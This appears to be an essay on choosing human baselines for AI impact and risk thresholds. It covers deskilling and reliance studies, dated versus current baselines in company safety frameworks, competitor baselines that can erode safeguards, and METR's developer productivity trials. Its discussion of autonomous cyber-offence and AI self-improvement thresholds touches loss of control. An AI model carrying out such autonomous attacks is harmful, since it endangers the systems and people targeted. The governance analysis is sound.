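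Neither study covers a whole career, and the experienced group in Norway went through all three phases in about a year. Endoscopists who had used AI for ten years, or who had trained with it from the start, might do much worse without it than either group.

### Skills and basic abilities

Cash and colleagues distinguish skills from basic cognitive abilities to judge how AI might affect the mind. People learn a skill to do a particular task, such as arithmetic or flying an aircraft. They use basic abilities, such as working memory and selective attention, to learn and exercise all their skills. Cash and colleagues expect that people who hand over a task entirely to AI will lose the skill or fail to acquire it, but they think the basic abilities may be less affected.

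Their main argument comes from attempts to improve these abilities. People who train on memory or attention tasks get better at those tasks but hardly improve at others. If years of research have found no exercise that raises basic abilities much, giving up some mental exercise may not lower them much either.

This inference is reasonable but not certain. Something that is hard to raise can still be easy to lower, like a top athlete's fitness. Cash and colleagues themselves note that schooling appears to have a modest effect on basic abilities, and they leave open whether decades of reliance on AI, or reliance in early childhood, could also affect them. They consider it far too early to say what the long-term effects will be.

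If they are right, a person who has lost a skill to AI could probably relearn it, because the capacities needed for learning are still there. That would make the loss less serious, but the baseline could still move. The city's licence depends on travellers' skill at finding their way across town, and the hospital's standard depends on radiologists' skill at finding tumours. A test of drivers' working memory might show no change in ten years, even while their unaided trips took longer and longer.

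### What people say about their reliance

People can come to rely on AI more without losing any ability, and surveys are the main way to find out whether their reliance is growing. Most surveys cover only one point in time, but Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, questioned the same 114 American adults three times over 14 months. Among other things, they measured dependence with a score from 5 to 20, which adds up five answers about matters such as overreliance and excessive use.

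The average score was 6.01 in June 2024, 6.33 in August 2024 and 6.87 in August 2025. The overall rise was statistically significant, but it was only about 6% of the scale, and the final average was still close to the minimum. Scores rose for 41% of participants and stayed the same or fell for the rest. Growing enthusiasm does not explain the rise, because participants' positive attitudes towards AI declined over the same 14 months and their motivation to use it was no higher at the end than at the start.

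Suh and colleagues recruited their 114 participants from an earlier experiment on social and emotional uses of chatbots, so the sample was small and unusual. In that experiment, 69 of them had talked to a chatbot daily for five weeks. By 2025, those 69 did not differ significantly from the rest in dependence scores. Another 35 people from the experiment did not complete the last survey. They were younger and more impulsive on average, though their earlier dependence scores were similar. The chatbots also improved during the year, so the survey cannot separate a change in people from a change in the product, and relying more on a better tool may be a sensible choice.

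A dependence score records how people judge their own habits. It does not measure dependence in the sense used for baselines, because nobody tested what the participants could do without AI. The questions may also fail to capture how people judge their own dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent on chatbots, but even they mostly disagreed with the statements that existing scales use to indicate dependence, including those in the scale behind the score that Suh and colleagues used.

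Many of the statements on these scales come from addiction research and concern distress or loss of control. The young adults surveyed by Milton and colleagues described a more ordinary kind of reliance. They said they turned to a chatbot first for almost any question, used it to save effort, and left learning or decisions to it. One said they had depended completely on AI to pass a maths class. The scales may therefore miss the kind of reliance that matters most for a human baseline, because someone who no longer looks at street signs when travelling, for example, may not feel anxious when the assistant is off.

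The amount of use is also an imperfect guide. In the survey by Suh and colleagues, people who used AI to manage their feelings or get through difficulties reported more trouble controlling their use, and this purpose explained more of the pattern than how often they used AI. The survey measured purpose and trouble at the same time, so it is unclear which came first. Still, a city that tracked only how many trips people took with the assistant might miss a change in what they used it for.

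Longer studies of people at work have mixed results. Suh and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists by Upol Ehsan and others, in which early improvements in performance could hide a gradual loss of expertise and independent judgement. They also cite research by Charlotte Kobiella and others on office workers who, after a year, had moved from experimenting with AI to using it more selectively, so reliance does not have to grow steadily once people know what a tool is good for.

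### Writing, conversation and code

AI can also change what people produce. Counting the letters people write with a chatbot would show how common assisted writing has become, but not whether people write differently without one.

An experiment by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, described by Cash and colleagues, comes closer to testing unaided writing. Participants learned about a topic using either a search engine or an AI, then wrote advice for a friend without any technology. The AI group spent less time learning and learned less, and their advice was shorter, less distinctive and rated less helpful. Using the AI thus affected what they later wrote without it, probably because of how they had gathered the information. This need not mean that they had become worse writers. In the work on imitating an AI's examples, by contrast, people's writing improved.

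If many people's advice became less distinctive, a baseline drawn from ordinary writing would narrow. An AI's standard phrases would then seem closer to how people write, and an unusual person's writing would seem further from the baseline.

The evidence here about conversation consists of individual accounts. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, some participants described people who paused in conversation to look up answers with AI, or who replied to questions with "ask ChatGPT". Others used AI to decide how to console a friend. One person objected to receiving such messages and wanted "an actual human response", which suggests that this person, at least, still expected people to reply without AI. If most people stopped minding, expected behaviour would have changed as well as actual behaviour.

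In programming, the work is changing from writing code to checking it. A programmer in the same survey said they used to write all their code but now had AI write large parts of it and spent more time on review. They had noticed their coding skills starting to fade. They also felt pressure to move faster, and remarked that "spending hours unaided on a problem has a low return on investment". The change in practice, the suspected loss of skill and the pressure to work faster could each reinforce the others.

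Reports from other workplaces fit this description. *The AI Deskilling Paradox* (Communications of the ACM, 2025) cites a survey in which office workers said generative AI made tasks feel easier. The researchers said these workers were leaving problem-solving to the system and focusing on collecting and combining its answers. In the same article, Matt Beane of the University of California, Santa Barbara, says senior programmers often work faster and better with AI, while junior ones lose the chance to learn by working alongside experts. The research organisation METR has struggled to find developers willing to work without AI.

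Programmers may also be getting better at reviewing code, so whether the baseline falls or rises depends on what a regulator measures. The baseline will probably get easier to beat if the regulator measures how long a programmer takes to write a program alone, but it could get harder if the regulator measures how many faults a programmer finds in somebody else's code.

### How far the evidence reaches

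The strongest evidence is for a short-term change in ability. Randomised experiments show that people who have just used a chatbot, particularly to get answers, do worse without it than people who worked alone. The effect appears within 15 minutes and in more than one kind of task, but its size varies, and nobody knows how much of it remains a day later.

Professionals may lose skill over months, but this is not established, since the Polish endoscopists found fewer adenomas while the Norwegian ones showed no clear decline. A small rise in self-reported scores over 14 months suggests growing reliance but does not establish it. The evidence that norms are changing is weaker still. Programmers and students describe new habits and expectations, but their accounts come from single surveys, which cannot show how fast a whole profession is changing.

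An impact threshold that regulators review every year would depend on changes over five or ten years. Today's chatbots have not existed that long, and the two studies that come closest, both of endoscopists, followed people for about six months and for a year or two.

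## Fixed-date and current baselines in AI companies' risk thresholds

AI companies have had to choose baselines for their safety frameworks, which set out when a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards, while researchers are still finding out how people change. One threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares a model's help with biological weapons to the tools people had in 2021. Other thresholds in the industry use the tools people have now, including rival AI models. The choice of baseline affects whether a model counts as dangerous.

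### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a new AI system adds relative to a stated baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, contrasts it with absolute risk, the total risk. The absolute risk of a catastrophe is hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, but a comparison can be informative even when nobody knows the absolute probabilities.

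For misuse, the human baseline is what a person could do without the new model, which depends on what else that person is allowed to use. Suppose a company tests whether people with basic training in biology can carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure, and 33 out of 100 succeed with its new model. The table uses invented figures to compare this result with four baselines.

| What people use instead of the new model | Successes per 100 people | Added by the new model |
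|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 5 | 28 |
| AI models available in 2023 | 10 | 23 |
| The company's previous model | 26 | 7 |
| A competitor's best model | 31 | 2 |

If the company requires special safeguards for any model that adds 10 or more successes, the new model needs them under the first two baselines but not under the last two.

The city's licence became easier to meet when travellers got worse at finding their own way, but a misuse threshold would become stricter if people's unaided skills declined. The threshold limits how much the company's model adds to people's abilities, and the model would add more if they could do less without AI. The threshold loosens when the alternatives improve, because people who can turn to a competitor's model already perform better with its help, which leaves each new model less to add.

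### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) call the two ends of this range a pre-AI baseline, which excludes modern AI systems, and a post-AI baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent in specifying which baseline they used.

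Whether a baseline is "pre-AI" depends on the date chosen. Alaga and Chen give the example of a world with only 2023-level technology, but ChatGPT was already widely used by then. OpenAI's 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, though not all language models. In the table, moving the baseline from 2021 to 2023 lowers the new model's marginal risk by 5 successes.

A post-AI baseline is a rolling baseline, because every release becomes part of what is already available. Alaga and Chen warn that each model may then appear incrementally safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. If three models in a row each add 9 successes per 100 people, all three stay under a limit of 10 added successes, but together they raise the total from 5 to 32 per 100. The same build-up of small steps can let an ineffective drug through a series of trials. AI risk can build up this way even if every company tests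 its models accurately and is right that its own release changes little.

Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state whether they use a pre-AI or a post-AI baseline, be more open about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The first recommendation takes almost no effort to follow. The third is much harder, because no developer controls what the others release. It also requires somebody to keep measuring against a pre-AI baseline, since a series of post-AI comparisons would not show when the total had become too high.

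### The dates in OpenAI's framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each of three categories of capability. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

| Category and level | A model reaches the threshold if it | Baseline |
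|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 |
| Biology and chemistry, Critical | enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention | No date |
| Cybersecurity, High | removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks | "Existing", with no date |
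| Cybersecurity, Critical | finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems by itself, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets | No date |
| AI self-improvement, High | has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant | Those researchers' 2024 baseline |
| AI self-improvement, Critical | is a superhuman research scientist, or brings about a generation of progress in a fifth of the time | For the second test, the pace of progress in 2024 |

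The dated baselines differ in how much AI use they include and in whether they describe behaviour or results. Novices with the tools of 2021 would be working largely without AI. OpenAI's researchers presumably used the company's chatbots in 2024, so their baseline is assisted behaviour as of that year. The Critical threshold uses the pace of progress in 2024, which is a result of the researchers' work rather than a way of working. OpenAI's example is the step between two of its models, o1 and o3. A Critical system would complete an equivalent step in about four weeks, a fifth of the time, which implies that the original took about 20 weeks. The system would also have to sustain the faster pace for several months.

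A fixed-date baseline is particularly useful when change is gradual. Suppose AI speeds up research by 40% every year. A company that compared each year with the one before would always measure 1.4 times the baseline pace, so it would never reach a threshold of five times. With 2024 as the baseline, research would be about twice as fast in 2026, nearly four times as fast in 2028 and more than five times as fast in 2029.

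Other parts of the framework are less clear about the date of the baseline. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm is "net new", meaning that people cannot "currently" cause it with existing tools and without frontier AI. The definition gives tools available as of 2021 as an example. A current baseline and a 2021 baseline would give different results if ordinary laboratory equipment had improved enough since 2021 that people no longer needed AI to cause the harm.

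The High threshold for cybersecurity is similarly ambiguous. On a literal reading, only the first model to remove an "existing" bottleneck would meet it, because the bottleneck would no longer exist when a second model was released. OpenAI probably does not intend this reading, and adding a baseline date to the threshold would rule it out.

Some thresholds hardly need a human baseline. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, classified the model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first to reach that level. According to OpenAI, Astra can work without human direction to break into many well-protected systems through previously unknown flaws, if it has suitable tools and access. OpenAI could reach this judgement without estimating how many flaws people would have found on their own.

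Even this threshold can move, because "well-protected" is not tied to a date. If defenders use AI to find and repair flaws first, a model as capable as Astra will get into fewer systems. It might then no longer count as Critical, which would be reasonable if the systems were harder to attack. A post-AI baseline could lower the same model's rating even if systems were no harder to attack, only because attackers had another model to use.

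### Weaker safeguards after a rival's release

The framework keeps the biology threshold tied to 2021 but lets the safeguards change with current events. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. One factor it considers is the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds.

A section on marginal risk goes further. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI reasons, the risk to the world could rise significantly and OpenAI's own safeguards could do less to reduce it. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires, on three conditions:

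1. It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this claim.

A model could therefore still rate as High by the 2021 standard but have weaker safeguards than a similar model had a year earlier.

The third condition would prevent a downward spiral in safeguards if every company followed it. Two companies cannot each have stronger safeguards than the other, so the one with the weaker safeguards could not use the other as a reason to lower its own. But if one company did not follow the condition, the others could weaken their safeguards each time it weakened its own, and still keep theirs slightly stronger.

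The first condition could stop them, depending on what OpenAI compares the overall risk with at each adjustment. The framework does not specify this. If OpenAI compares it with the level after the previous adjustment, three increases might each be too small to matter, even though together they would raise the risk meaningfully above its level before the first.

### Whether OpenAI's dates survive

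OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company complies with Californian and European rules. Its risk tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons repeat the comparison with tools available in 2021, but the framework omits the 2024 dates. It now places self-improvement under loss of control. To reach the second tier of that category, a model must have an impact broadly equivalent to an expert human's on complex, sustained tasks. At the third tier, the model is superior to the most expert humans on most complex projects.

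Neither tier specifies a year or whether the expert uses AI. If the comparison is with experts using the latest tools, the standard rises whenever the tools improve. If it is with experts working alone, the standard could fall as they lose practice, so a model would reach the tier sooner. The older baselines nevertheless remained in force. When OpenAI (2026) published the new document, it stated that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

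Three months later, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the decision came after Astra neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, much of the framework dates from 2023, and OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing the thresholds it first set that year.

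OpenAI still used the existing framework to classify Astra in September. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards from research to public release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten framework by the end of that month, so the 2021 and 2024 baselines remained in effect, though they might soon change.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Like the biology threshold, such a limit would need a date and a list of permitted tools for its human baseline. If "people" means people with the best AI assistants of the day, the limit rises whenever those assistants improve.

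### Anthropic's reference period

Anthropic uses a period of several years as the baseline for its AI research threshold. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, refers to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" (Anthropic, 2026). Because this baseline is an average over several years, an unusually fast or slow 2024 would affect it much less than it would affect OpenAI's.

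Even with the dates, it was unclear what to measure. Readers pointed out that the wording could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified the definition in version 3.1. If 60% of progress comes from researchers' work and 40% from additional chips, doubling researchers' productivity raises the overall pace by only 60%. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the threshold as AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which capabilities improve.

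In a filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had stated that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner explains that both statements can be true because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Many models can together double the pace of progress even if none does so alone, and a threshold applied only to single models could miss this.

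The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. This finding compares the current pace with and without AI, whereas the threshold refers to progress between 2018 and 2024. Suppose that more chips and staff alone would have made progress 1.5 times as fast as in those years, and that AI multiplies that pace by 1.4. Progress is then 2.1 times as fast as it was, but AI accounts for only part of the increase. Since the threshold is about acceleration caused by AI, Anthropic also has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI.

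A company that uses a fixed reference period may still fail to notice a change in time. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might fail to do so again.

The consequences of crossing a threshold can also change while its date stays the same. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi repeats Nathan Calvin's objection that version 3 "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. In late November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times notes that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days in the same post, though he said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time.

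### Competitors as the baseline

OpenAI is not the only company that allows for rivals' weaker safeguards. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a safety framework, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. Most of these references were recent:

| Company | How competitors' models enter the framework, as of October 2025 |
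|---|---|
| Anthropic | May lower its safeguards if another developer passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent ones; would then call for US regulation |
| OpenAI | May adjust its safeguards under the three conditions above |
| Google DeepMind | May adjust security if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security |
| Meta | Counts a model as critical only if the threat would not occur without that particular model |
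| Microsoft | Compares a model with other available tools, including current open-weights models |
| Amazon | Looks for help beyond what public research or existing tools provide, which may include other models |

Anthropic broadened its provision in October 2024 and kept the broader version in its May 2025 revision. The 2023 version applied only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic would have consulted government authorities first. Google DeepMind moved partly in the other direction. In September 2025, it removed a line from February that said its adoption of its protocols might depend on other organisations adopting similar ones.

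Because Meta's test uses a post-AI baseline, its wording could miss a risk that more than one model creates. If two companies had equally capable models that could each enable the same attack, removing only one model would not prevent it. If both companies used Meta's wording, neither model would be critical, even though the attack would be impossible if neither model existed. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies its test.

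They also point out that using competitors as a baseline is unusual. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But an aviation company would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. Biosecurity is a closer parallel, since one more laboratory working with a virus may add little risk if several already do, but those laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight.

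### How competitor baselines can erode standards

A company that wants to lower its safeguards on these grounds has to establish that the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. A rival's model is harder to judge than a company's own, because the rival may exaggerate the model's performance in public and keep some safeguards secret.

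These mistakes can lower standards across the industry. A company that overestimates a rival's model, or overlooks some of its safeguards, may conclude that it can relax its own. The rival could then make the same comparison.

Even if the assessments are correct, the total risk stays the same only if two conditions hold. First, it must not grow with the number of people who use poorly protected models. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely for risks such as harmful health advice. Second, the risks must not compound. People may be able to do more harm with two models that have different strengths than with either alone.

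If companies compare themselves with competitors anyway, standards could erode suddenly, with one company's defection leading many others to lower their safeguards at the same time. Standards could also erode gradually, through increases in risk that are each too small to notice but add up over the years. Williams and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of such "risk creep" and suggested that companies harmonise their practices.

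A fixed-date baseline protects better against gradual change, because a company that measures every model against 2021 will eventually see a large difference. It does little against sudden change if the company keeps its threshold but lowers the safeguards the threshold requires. Public acknowledgement, as in OpenAI's second condition, would at least make a sudden change visible.

### The case for a current baseline

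The main reason to use a current baseline is that it shows the effect of a single decision. In the laboratory example, 31 out of 100 people already succeed with a competitor's model. If the company withholds its own model, at most 2 fewer will succeed, although the comparison with 2021 gives a difference of 28. Safeguards also use computing resources. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, and a company may reasonably ask how the world benefits from it.

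This argument is strongest when nobody can withdraw the alternative. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), people can copy them and run the model themselves. But if a competitor's model runs only on the competitor's own servers, the competitor can add safeguards or switch it off, perhaps because a regulator insists or other companies do the same. Treating such a model as permanent assumes that the competitor will never make such changes.

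The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to make a similar distinction. Williams and colleagues read it as allowing comparisons with open models for security risks, meaning those addressed by measures such as protecting a model from theft. They find it less clear whether the code allows comparisons with competitors for safety risks.

The figure of 2 also assumes that everyone who might misuse the new model knows about the competitor's model and has access to it. If the new model is cheaper or has many more users, releasing it without safeguards could add more than 2 successes per 100 people.

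A current baseline also helps companies distinguish between new models. Once AI is far better than the tools of 2021, almost any capable model will exceed a 2021 baseline. A small model that offers no more help than last year's free one would then need the same safeguards as the most dangerous model on the market. The 2021 baseline would also be of little use to a company deciding which models to test first.

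But a threshold is meant to determine whether safeguards are necessary, and it can do that without ranking the models that cross it. If hundreds of models cross it, the problem may be that many models are dangerous, not that the threshold is too low. Companies could still use a current baseline to decide where to focus their effort.

### The case against a dated baseline

A baseline from a past year gets harder to reconstruct as records are lost. To measure what novices could do in 2021, a company would ideally test novices who had only the tools of that year, but it cannot give them the web as it was then. Archives preserve many pages, but not every forum or the order in which a search engine would have listed results. Some programs from 2021 no longer run, and today's search engines often answer questions with AI. Novices have changed too, since many have learned to look things up by asking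 a chatbot. A trial's control group can therefore show, at best, how well people today do with a partial copy of the old tools.

These problems are much smaller when the baseline is a result recorded at the time. OpenAI can look up how long it took to get from o1 to o3 without asking its researchers to work as they did in 2024. Anthropic's reference period, 2018 to 2024, is an intermediate case. The models are on record, but the measured progress between them depends on the tests used to compare them, and those tests may be of little use for assessing newer models. A company that expects to need a dated baseline can reduce these problems by saving its test questions, tools and results from the start.

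A fixed-date baseline may also become less relevant if the old tools disappear from everyday life. If hardly anyone can still work as people did in 2021, a company cannot use a 2021 baseline to work out what people would do if it withheld its model. This is a good reason not to use such a baseline to predict the effect of a single release. It matters less for judging how much more dangerous the world has become, because that comparison is valid even if nobody can return to 2021.

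Finally, a fixed-date baseline makes unrelated changes look like effects of the model. Suppose 5 people in 100 could succeed without AI in 2021, 12 could now because of better equipment and published protocols, and 33 succeed with the new model. Against the 2021 baseline, the model appears to add 28 successes. Compared with what people could do today without AI, it adds 21, and the other 7 come from the equipment and protocols.

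In this case, the error makes the rule stricter, which a cautious company could accept. But the error can also make the rule looser. If suppliers of biological materials have begun to check their customers more carefully, only 2 people in 100 might succeed without AI today. The model then adds 31 successes, and the comparison with 2021 understates its effect by 3. A company can correct for such changes only by estimating what people would do now without AI, and it has more to correct for as the fixed date gets older.

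These problems don't justify using a competitor's model as the only baseline. A dated baseline can be wrong by several successes per 100 people because of poor records or other changes, but in the example, switching to the competitor's model removes 26 of the 28. The dated baseline is therefore better for deciding whether a model needs safeguards, as long as the company corrects it for changes unrelated to AI. The current baseline is more useful for choosing between the options a company has today, such as which release to delay.

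A company could publish both figures for every model, which would also satisfy Alaga and Chen's request that companies state which baseline they use. In the example, it would report 28 more successes than with the tools of 2021 and 2 more than with the best competing model. If the first figure grew each year while the second stayed small, regulators would see that risk was accumulating across the industry even though no single release added much.

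## Estimating what people would do without AI

The no-AI counterfactual is an estimate of how people would behave now if nobody had deployed the AI. It is meant to include changes that would have happened anyway, which a fixed-date baseline misses, and to exclude changes the AI caused, which a rolling baseline includes.

In the city with the navigation assistant, drivers without it took 40 minutes to cross town in the first year and 46 in the tenth. Suppose 2 of the extra minutes come from a new one-way system and 4 from lost practice.

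| Baseline in the tenth year | Minutes | Includes the one-way system | Includes lost practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year record | 40 | No | No |
| No-AI counterfactual | 42 | Yes | No |
| Assistant switched off today | 46 | Yes | Yes |

If the city requires assisted trips to be no slower than the baseline, a 44-minute assisted trip passes only against drivers who switch the assistant off today. A 41-minute trip fails against the first-year record, even though the average driver would now need 42 minutes if the city had never had the assistant.

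The 40 and the 46 come from timing drivers. The 42 has to be inferred, because nobody can time drivers in a version of the city that never had the assistant.

### Switching the AI off today

The easiest way to approximate what people would do without AI is to take it away for a while and measure what they do. This shows how they manage after years of using it, which is useful to someone worried about an outage. It is less suitable as a baseline for judging AI's impact, because the results include any dependence people have already formed.

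A score that starts from people's current ability can hide this dependence. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) proposes a test of how well people cope when an AI begins to give bad advice. One version divides each person's performance after the advice gets worse by their performance before. A traveller who reaches 90 destinations before the change and 81 after it keeps 90% of their performance. A traveller who falls from 70 to 63 also keeps 90%, even if ten years of using the assistant had already lowered their starting point from 90 to 70. The score measures how well people cope with bad advice, as Liu intended, but it doesn't measure the earlier loss.

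Drivers' surroundings have changed too. Without the navigation assistant, the city might have put up better signs, and shops might still sell street maps. A driver who switches the assistant off today has neither, and may do worse than someone with the same skills would have done in a city that never had it. But the assistant may also have reduced traffic on the main roads, which would make even an unaided trip faster.

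The estimate also depends on which AI the city assumes is absent. If only one supplier's product were missing, most drivers would presumably have bought another, so the estimate would still describe assisted behaviour. To estimate how AI in general has affected drivers, the city has to assume that no assistants were available.

### METR's first trial with programmers

METR has tried repeatedly to measure how programmers work without AI. For its first trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 developers who worked on large public software projects and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had an average of five years' experience on their own project.

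Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't choose easier ones for either condition. Becker and colleagues measured the effect as:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1

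Across 246 tasks averaging two hours each, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (S = 0.19). They had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after finishing, they still believed it had cut the time by 20%.

The trial tested what developers do when AI is switched off, which can differ from what they would do if they had never had it. In early 2025 the difference was probably small, because the developers had not had much time to forget how to work without AI. They had typically been programming for over ten years, and although nearly all had used chatbots, only 44% had previously used Cursor, the AI code editor that most of them worked with in the trial.

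### The second trial and the missing tasks

In August 2025, METR began a larger trial in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. By then, developers had begun to use AI agents, which can carry out a whole programming task by themselves. METR (2026) published the raw results with a warning that they were unreliable.

| Group | Change in time when AI is allowed | Confidence interval |
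|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Original developers who returned, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Taken at face value, the results show that AI had gone from slowing developers down to speeding them up slightly, though neither later result rules out a slowdown. But many developers were no longer willing to work without AI. Some refused to join the study because they did not want to do half their work that way. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks in case the coin flip assigned them to work without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

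The developers withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so the trial probably underestimates AI's effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI cuts six of them to 9 hours and four to 2 hours, which brings the average down to 6.2 hours, a saving of 38%. If the developer submits only the first six, the measured saving is 10%.

METR noticed other problems with its trial. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. Those using several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken. Pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. METR thinks its developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers the trial only very weak evidence of how much faster.

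An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), gives a rough idea of what may be missing. It found a speedup of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. The overall speedup rose to about 20% when TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains. That estimate is deliberately high, and no analysis of the submitted tasks can establish how long the withheld ones would have taken.

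### Six other ways to measure

METR lists six alternatives to the design that failed. Each avoids some of the trouble.

| Method | What it could improve | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with better pay | More developers may keep to the rules | The results cover only a short period |
| Observational data, such as records of code and of conversations with AI | Nobody has to give up AI | The records do not show the same work done without it |
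| Questionnaires | Carefully chosen questions could give useful signals | People may misjudge how they would have worked |
| Fixed tasks chosen by the researchers | Developers cannot hold tasks back | The tasks may differ from a developer's own work |
| Tests of what AI agents can finish by themselves | No unaided developers are necessary | The tests do not measure people |
| Assigning each developer to AI or no AI for all tasks | Fewer tasks go missing | More developers may refuse to take part, and the results are less precise |

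Better experiments would show more accurately what happens when developers stop using AI now. But even if the control group followed every rule, its members would already be used to AI. If they have lost practice at working without it, the measured benefit of AI will include the effect of that loss. In a report on a later survey, METR (2026) also points out that such trials might become steadily more expensive because the extra effort of doing a task without AI keeps growing.

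### Which tasks people would have done

People with AI also choose different work. A developer who is asked how long last week's tasks would have taken without AI may truthfully answer "three weeks". But without AI, the developer would not have attempted some of those tasks.

METR (2026) distinguishes three measures in a note on task substitution. "Old tasks" are those a person would do on a typical day without AI, and "new tasks" are those they choose once AI is available. METR's more technical companion note defines the gain, or uplift, on each:

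uplift on old tasks = (sum of t⁰x⁰) / (sum of t¹x⁰)

uplift on new tasks = (sum of t⁰x¹) / (sum of t¹x¹)

Here t⁰ and t¹ are the times a type of task takes before and after AI, and x⁰ and x¹ are the numbers of such tasks the person does. The remaining measure, uplift in value, is the factor by which the person's work becomes more valuable when they are free to change what they do.

In METR's example, an engineer splits an 8-hour day evenly between writing documents and changing code. Each document or code change takes an hour, so the engineer produces four of each. AI then halves the time for a code change, and the engineer, still splitting the day evenly, produces four documents and eight changes. The old workload would now take 6 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 33%, while the new workload would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 50%. If the value of the day's work is the square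 root of the product of documents and changes, it rises by 41%.

The gaps between the three measures of uplift widen as AI gets better. If a code change used to take 5 hours and now takes 1, uplift is 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. Uplift in value always lies between the other two if people divide their time as well as possible and judge correctly how much AI helps with each task. METR warns that real people may do neither, which could reverse the order. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that people do only because AI has cut the time it takes.

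A regulator should ask people about the tasks they did before they had AI, because those are the tasks they would be doing without it. If the regulator instead asks how they would manage this week's tasks unaided, the answers will describe people struggling with work they would never have taken on, which makes them look less capable than they would have been. Similarly, if an AI assistant has led drivers to cross town by back streets they would never have tried, timing them on those routes without it makes the baseline too slow.

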